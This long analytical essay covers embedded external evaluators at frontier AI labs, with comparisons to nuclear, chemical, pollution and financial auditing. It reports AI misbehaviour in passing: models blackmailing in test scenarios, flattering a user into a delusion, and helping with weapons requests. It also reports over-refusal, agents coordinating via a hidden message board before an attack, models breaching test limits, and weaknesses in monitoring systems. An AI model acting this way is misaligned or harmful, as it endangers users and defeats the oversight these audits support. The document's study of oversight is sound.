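METR and Redwood Research tried a version of embedding before anyone made a public pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used company devices that stayed in the building.

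The researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected future exercises to be more transparent.

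This trial met the Forum's conditions fairly well on access but badly on publication. Readers of the summary can't judge how serious the weaknesses were or whether OpenAI left out anything important. There was good reason to withhold the details in August, because a precise account of how to evade a monitor would help anyone trying to evade it, possibly including an AI agent. That reason is weaker once the repairs are in place, and an outside check of the repairs would reveal very little about how to evade the monitor.

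### Anthropic's three tiers

On the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment, meaning how far they act as their developer intends. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

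The announcement left most of the terms open, and Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could examine and how it would report. The deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture can do the same work for other AI developers. Anthropic pays for the work directly, which the Forum's letter allows if the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The ban on other significant business is harder to meet for a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI.

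Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR may publish on the company's risks, incidents, and safety practices without prior approval.

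UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of evaluator:

- At the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval.
- At the top, evaluators have close to an employee's access. METR was the only one there in October.

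Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control therefore holds for two of the three levels. Requiring permission to publish is easy to defend for a narrow test of biological weapons knowledge, since the results may be dangerous, but would be harder to defend for a general review of the company's conduct.

Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because bank inspectors have legal powers and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

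### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

In September, leaders of other companies also publicly supported embedding. The Forum's letter links to supportive posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Nadella added that a handful of organisations shouldn't control the oversight.

Google DeepMind and Meta, but not SpaceXAI, had also taken part in METR's spring review of internal AI agents. The podcaster Robert Wiblin describes the review as a close collaboration, though the on-site part took place at Anthropic.

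Later in September, executives of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were among those who signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could keep that pledge by hiring a firm that works entirely off-site, so signing does not commit it to embedding evaluators.

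### The October dispute over publication

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict editorial control. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The company said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators until they had built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that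 evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The summer trial doesn't fit OpenAI's description, because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The claim about 5 October comes from unnamed sources, but these documented terms make it believable. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced a week after the talks reportedly shifted, gave METR the freedom that the company had just described.

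Both companies say they are protecting trade secrets, which they fear an evaluator could pass to a rival. The fear is reasonable, but evaluators may need that same information as evidence, as with Alder's scoring code.

A right to redact does less damage if the evaluator can tell readers about it. The agreements differ on this point:

| Arrangement | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
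|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, August–October | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed evidence, and how this limits the report |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced in October | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | What kind of material is missing, and whether METR thinks the removal justified |
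| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

### What METR found at Anthropic

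The largest published result of deep access so far is METR's study of the speed of AI development. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study began well before the September pledge and was separate from it.

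METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had access to data on training and computing power, the scores of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks before and after October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that the overall speed-up on well-specified tasks was about 2 times, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3.

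METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later rate look more impressive. But the estimate could turn out too low if AI takes over more of the research.

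Anthropic's own documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because its access allowed it to include newer, unreleased models. The difference is small given the width of the interval, but including these models matters more for interpreting the trend. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks this interpretation fails once the internal models are included.

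In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they worked about 12 times as fast as they would without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A company reporting on itself might have advertised the figure to impress investors or left it out to calm regulators.

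But readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it considered most useful. McCandlish conceded that this made the work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

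His argument is serious, because a description of what makes AI research faster is dual-use information. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's competitive position, and the public cannot tell how much of the missing material was withheld for each reason. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The agreement announced in October has a much shorter list of permitted redactions. If the six METR employees at Anthropic reach a similarly sensitive finding, the company will have to allow more of the evidence to be published or interpret "model architecture" broadly enough to cover it.

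The report has already put some pressure on Anthropic, whose safety policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, judging by the report and the policy. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands under the policy.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI hopes the access will let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table draws on the parties' announcements, several of which Mowshowitz quotes at length, and on OpenAI's statements to the press.

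| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did training encourage models to work covertly against OpenAI, and would OpenAI detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | What do models' internals show during training, and how can OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour? |
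| Duration and staff | Four months; six people | Two assessments, the second agreed only in preliminary form | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers, who study models' internals |
| Materials | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of interventions, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, attempts from training and testing, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |
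| Contact with employees | Only those OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest names | Under OpenAI's general terms, discussions where the evaluation needs them | Only those OpenAI has approved | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the work |
| Publication and redaction | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information | Under OpenAI's general terms, findings after it redacts confidential information | One report under Transluce's control; OpenAI may ask to redact non-public information | Some findings as the work proceeds |
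| Main limits | Agreed claims, models and periods only | One training run at first; narrower than METR had proposed | No publication of results on internal-only models | "Deep access", without a public definition |

Goodfire's agreement differs from the others because its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and will report mainly to the people they are helping. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but under the distinctions Brundage and colleagues draw between evaluation and audit, it is closer to engineering help than to an independent check.

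Apollo's team is large for this field. Six people working for four months amounts to 24 person-months, compared with about six weeks of work by the two researchers in the summer trial. According to UA.News, OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would reveal intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo would have trouble proving a breach of that promise, since unfavourable data about a training method is usually also intellectual property.

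METR has the most freedom within its subject. It can set its own priorities for the selected training run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than the assessment METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR had said outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

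The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is the most troubling term in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will examine at least one such model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal-only model, and if Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar one, it could not publish the result. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but the organisations that such a model might break into would not know about them.

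### When an employee tells an assessor something

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that staff noticed a faulty grader in the spring and let the training run continue for a week. The remark is directly relevant to whether training encouraged subversion. Under the agreement, Apollo can publish information from such a conversation only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true.

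Apollo would first look for the grader's logs. If they showed the week's delay, Apollo could report it without mentioning the engineer. Without the logs, it would ask OpenAI to attest to the delay. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

This procedure is reasonable because the engineer may have misremembered or seen only part of what happened, and an audit report shouldn't rest on gossip. But a company can keep the substance of the remark out of the report by declining to attest, and readers then learn only that something is missing. A better rule might let Apollo publish an unconfirmed account, labelled as one person's recollection, next to the company's reply.

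The approved list of employees is a tighter restriction. Boise State Public Radio reports that if somebody who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company would then know if an unlisted engineer wanted to discuss a worry about a manager's decision, which is likely to discourage the people with the most to say. In its letter, the Forum asks for candid, direct, one-on-one conversations. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

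### Settling disputes and working for rivals

Evaluators and companies will disagree about access and redactions, so they need a way to settle disputes. Transluce must first take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and it is presumably more independent than the executives. But every step takes place within OpenAI, whereas the chemical weapons inspectorate has final say over its own reports.

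Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives Transluce some leverage, because OpenAI has a reason to refuse fewer requests if it expects the refusals to be made public.

The fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors has led to other proposals. According to Reuters, measures discussed in October included having company employees watch embedded teams work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A cooling-off period would go further by also keeping evaluators away from rivals for some months after they leave.

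Such rules protect secrets but reduce safety somewhat, because they limit what an assessor can carry from one company to the next, as the auditor did from Alder to Cedar. AI changes quickly, so that knowledge could be out of date after a six-month gap. The effect on safety also depends on whether the rule applies to individuals or organisations. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rule for organisations would force it to choose between them, while a rule for individuals would only require it to staff two separate teams. Those teams could still share general lessons, such as a better way to search transcripts, if their contracts allowed it.

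### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees before it announced the November agreements. They said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote in November that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

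Boise State Public Radio's report describes the former employees' concerns but not why OpenAI fired them. The order of events doesn't establish that they lost their jobs for supporting outside scrutiny, though it may suggest it. Their criticism of OpenAI's policy may be right whatever the reason they left. Korbak's criticism of the access terms carries some weight because he knew from experience what investigators need from an insider.

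The episode also shows a gap in the Forum's conditions, which protect evaluators from retaliation but don't mention the employees who help them. Embedded evaluators rely on employees who know where the records are and which questions to ask. If staff believe that helping evaluators will hurt their careers, they will give polite but unhelpful answers, even if the evaluators' written terms are generous.

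### Do the agreements amount to employee-level access?

OpenAI's November agreements do not give assessors what Altman promised. Transluce acknowledges this in an announcement that is otherwise friendly to the company. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord in its announcement. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly meet the Accord, whose terms are much less demanding than Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI did not mention the pledge.

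OpenAI pointed to the lack of standards and said it expected the relationships to deepen. It was right that no law or industry-wide agreement fixed the terms, but several proposals for such terms existed by then. They included the Forum's letter and AEF-1, a standard for evaluation conditions that METR had already used in its spring review. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, recommended continuous assessment, detailed reports at least once a quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later. Most of these proposals came from evaluators or their allies, and OpenAI was free to reject them.

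Anthropic's agreement with METR is stronger evidence against OpenAI's reply. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and had similar secrets to protect, yet a month earlier it had given six outsiders access close to that of its own risk teams. The arrangement may still disappoint in practice, but it shows that the lack of standards didn't prevent a company from offering more access.

Whether the narrower access matters depends on the question the evaluator is trying to answer. To test the claim that training did not reward subversion, Apollo needs training attempts and their scores far more than it needs everyone's messages. A small, well-chosen set of records may settle a specific claim more convincingly than a vague permission to look around. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research also told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results apply much beyond the settings of the test, a problem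 that more access to Slack would not solve.

OpenAI said it wanted to find problems that nobody had thought to ask about, and evaluators with narrow access are much less likely to find them. An outsider who could read internal messages and talk to engineers might have heard about the agents' improvised message board before the July attack and asked what else the agents were doing. An assessor limited to agreed claims, models and periods would have learned of the board only by luck.

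Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published in late September 2026, argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted less access than that for a pilot at OpenAI. It called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights and valued OpenAI's agreement that it could describe the limits publicly, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Accepting was probably sensible, since refusing would have left the public with no report, but it also illustrates the weak bargaining position that evaluators complain about.

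OpenAI's claim that access will deepen has some support. Unlike METR and Redwood in the summer, both Apollo and Transluce won the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo will also have far more people on site for far longer. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. Transluce's first six weeks end in mid-January. Apollo gave no starting date, but its four months would run until mid-March even if its team started on the day of the announcement.

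## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditor

Apollo and METR work inside AI companies by invitation, and the companies can choose not to invite them back. Even an auditor with excellent access may lack the skill to understand what it sees, or have a financial reason to report less than it finds. Four kinds of organisation could audit a frontier AI developer.

| Auditor | Expertise | Access | Main conflict of interest |
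|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Very high, since it builds similar systems | Narrow, because its staff would learn trade secrets | It gains if the other company looks bad, but may be gentle if it expects a review in return |
| Industry body | High if members lend it their engineers | Wide in nuclear power; in AI, whatever members choose to share | The companies it reviews fund and govern it |
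| Private third party | Uneven, with few specialists | Whatever the company agrees to | The company chooses it, often pays it, and decides whether to have it back |
| Government institute | High in security matters, though public pay makes hiring hard | Mostly voluntary in the United States and Britain | Political pressure, and a wish to help the country's own companies |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

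In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results that August, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
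| Access | The public interface for software developers, with some outside filters relaxed | The same |
| Behaviours | Helping with misuse, flattering users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Obeying the right instruction when two conflict, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming |
| Best result | o3 was as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, or better | The Claude models were very good at keeping to their developer's instructions |
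| Worst result | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini |

Anthropic did most of its testing with an AI agent built on Claude, which invented situations and played the user. A second Claude model graded the conversations, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making bombs and drugs and with planning terrorist attacks, and in most cases a direct request was enough. Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery, and in one conversation even o3 encouraged a simulated cancer patient's belief that her doctor was poisoning her. In a separate scenario that gave models a chance to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

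OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests. The refusals kept errors down but made the models less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but hallucinated more. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic couldn't run any test that requires reading a model's private reasoning. One of OpenAI's tests reused prompts that its testers had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before either report came out, so some findings were already dated.

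A company that audits a rival has reasons to be both harsh and lenient. Anthropic could win customers by making OpenAI's models look dangerous, but OpenAI was testing Claude at the same time, which gave both companies a reason to be gentle. Anthropic's praise for o3 is more believable because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. However, the companies exchanged results before publishing, to avoid misunderstandings, and outsiders can't tell whether either company softened its findings.

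These were evaluations rather than audits as Brundage and colleagues use the term, because neither company saw the other's training records, incidents or unreleased models. Neither seems likely to allow that. Bowman and colleagues expect such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and need expertise in unfamiliar models. They suggest that developers publish their tests. Rivals could then use each other's ideas without inspecting each other, though published tests may end up in training data.

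### Peer review in nuclear power

American nuclear utilities let their peers see far more. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every US commercial reactor operator has joined.

About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team, which includes engineers and managers on loan from other utilities, watches operators at work, inspects maintenance and questions staff, then reports to the utility's chief executive. INPO gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. The public doesn't see the rating, so plant staff have less reason to hide problems.

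At an annual conference, INPO tells the heads of the utilities how each plant scored, and an executive with a poor rating has to face colleagues who could suffer for his plant's mistakes. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the regulator against every reactor. The utilities' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

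The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs this system with its power to shut down reactors. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely needs to go to the NRC, because a utility that ignores its peers knows that INPO could.

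Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to around one or fewer in the 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules in that period and operators gained experience. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so there was no outside group to compare them with.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had lost the public's trust too. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and favourable opinion of the American industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Nash observes that trade associations usually impose environmental codes in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

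All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste but set no minimum reduction, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a form signed by its chief executive. When King and Lenox wrote their study, published in 2000, no outsider had to verify the forms and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes. Competition law was part of the reason, because it often limits how far companies may punish each other for breaking a collective agreement.

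King and Lenox describe how some scholars expected shame, new norms and shared know-how to improve members' behaviour without penalties, while others expected careless companies to join for the good name and do little. Membership could even hide poor behaviour, because outsiders would find it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones.

The results mostly support the pessimists. King and Lenox studied a sample of about 1,500 companies and found that the programme's members cut their pollution more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). This alone doesn't prove that the programme failed, because companies whose pollution was hard to cut may have been keener to join.

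Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to deal with that difficulty in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its plants' pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year over the same period.

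The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants and estimated that membership made accidents about 69% less likely, or three fewer a year for every 100 plants. Both estimates depend on the instruments being sound, which nobody can fully test. If both are right, a likely explanation is that an explosion badly harms the company itself, while pollution mostly harms other people. A weak industry code may do little more than help companies do what already serves their interests.

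The association later stopped relying on self-assessment and made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King believes that his work with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he concludes that successful schemes need clear and impartial checks, as well as pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation.

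### Which industry do AI companies resemble?

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | A few dozen | About 180 members, and many others outside | A handful |
| Would one company's accident hurt the rest? | Yes, severely | Yes | Probably |
| Competition between members | Very little when INPO began | Considerable | Intense |
| Targets | Common standards of operation | Set by each company | Set largely by each company |
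| Inspection | Regular, by peers | None for the first decade or so | By invitation |
| Power behind the scheme | A regulator that can close a plant, and an insurer | Expulsion, never used | Fines for breaking some laws, but no operating licence to suspend |

Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, and they probably share a reputation. If six chief executives met each year to hear how each company had scored, the meeting could be quite uncomfortable for the one whose company scored lowest. In most other ways, AI companies are more like the early Responsible Care members. They write their own safety frameworks and choose their own thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum has announced no penalty for a member that falls short.

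Competition is the biggest obstacle to copying the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in AI. Nuclear utilities could lend each other engineers because most of them sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so a visitor who learned a better way to maintain a pump did not harm the host. An engineer from one AI company who spent two weeks reading a rival's training code would learn how to build a better product. AI companies could use retired engineers or a permanent staff instead, but their knowledge would be less current, which matters more in AI because its methods change much faster than reactors do.

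### Government institutes

Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, and they can work with classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that private auditors never see. The UK AI Security Institute had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025, far more than most non-profit evaluators. The UK institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found flaws in unreleased models that developers then fixed. OpenAI thinks government institutes are particularly useful for standardising the software that runs safety tests, which would make future exercises like the one with Anthropic easier.

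But both institutes depend mainly on voluntary agreements for access, unlike the NRC. A government may also want its own country's companies to win, or change an institute's priorities after an election. Government assessors can make serious mistakes too. In July 2026, models went beyond the limits of a test at the British institute, though the institute's own monitoring caught them. The institutes could usefully examine the risks that require secret knowledge and check a sample of private auditors' work on the other risks.

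### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on private auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to commission an annual audit. The plant picks an auditor and pays for three visits, and the auditor sends the pollution readings to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a dishonest auditor could lose its certificate.

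*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it would cost most auditors to take and analyse all the samples. Some auditors had evidently skipped the measurements and made up the numbers.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They chose about half at random to stay under the old rules. For the others, they made four changes:

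1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

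Near the end, the engineers also visited a sample of plants still under the old rules, and their dust readings showed how the fraud worked. Auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit and that 73% of the plants were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found 59% of the plants above the limit and only 19% in that narrow band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

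Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and limiting the effect of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.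 In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

### Why the experiment can't show which change worked

Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, so their experiment measures only the combined effect. It gives no direct estimate of what would happen if a government adopted only the surprise visits, because no group of plants had surprise visits while still choosing and paying their own auditors.

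To separate the effects of four changes completely, researchers would need a group for every combination, or 16 in all. With 473 plants, each group would have had about 30, too few to detect any but very large differences.

Reported pollution under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the bonuses helped, although something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a surprise inspection of one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that inspectors could visit those plants too.

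Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would win business even with some risk of a surprise visit. Without those visits, a plant could pay its assigned auditor to cheat. A fixed fee that doesn't cover the work encourages an auditor to make up results, whoever made the assignment. Anyone who adopts only one of these changes for AI auditing is therefore guessing that it works without the others.

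AI audits also lack the repeatable measurements that Gujarat had and a regulator that acts on bad results, as Gujarat's did. An engineer could repeat a pollution reading with the same instrument, but two competent AI auditors may disagree about what to measure. An honest report on an AI company may change nothing if no customer, insurer or authority reacts to it.

### How the United States reformed financial auditing

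American financial auditors went through a similar crisis. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit work. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts that its audited accounts did not properly show, and Andersen soon collapsed too.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor instead of the managers. A partner may lead a company's audit for only five years. If someone who worked on a company's audit takes a senior financial job there within a year, the audit firm can't continue as its auditor.

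Congress still lets companies choose and pay their auditors and keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but the proposal failed.

The act's main innovation was an auditor of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It is a private non-profit under the SEC's supervision, and gets most of its money from fees on listed companies rather than from the audit firms it inspects. It registers audit firms, writes standards, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The board publishes the faults they find in individual audits without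 naming the client. It keeps criticism of the firm's general quality controls secret for a year, and publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem within that time.

Foreign companies provide some evidence of the effect of inspections. The board can inspect auditors of US-listed companies in many countries, but for years some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups of auditors. Those the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. He found no such difference before inspections began, which makes differences between countries a less likely explanation. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett reported in 2020 that American share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits once a company's auditor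 became subject to inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Inspection has not made bad audits rare. In 2023, inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. This figure overstates the problem across the industry because inspectors mostly pick risky audits, but it is still a poor record after twenty years of inspections. The inspectors can also be compromised. The audit firm KPMG hired people from the board who gave it confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for staff cheating on training exams.

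### Who pays the AI evaluators?

AI evaluators are much smaller than the companies they examine. AVERI, the auditing research institute that took part in Google's secure enclave trial, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff for two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). AVERI describes itself as a think tank and doesn't intend to become a large auditor. METR and Apollo, which do assess companies, could each commit about six people to one developer that autumn.

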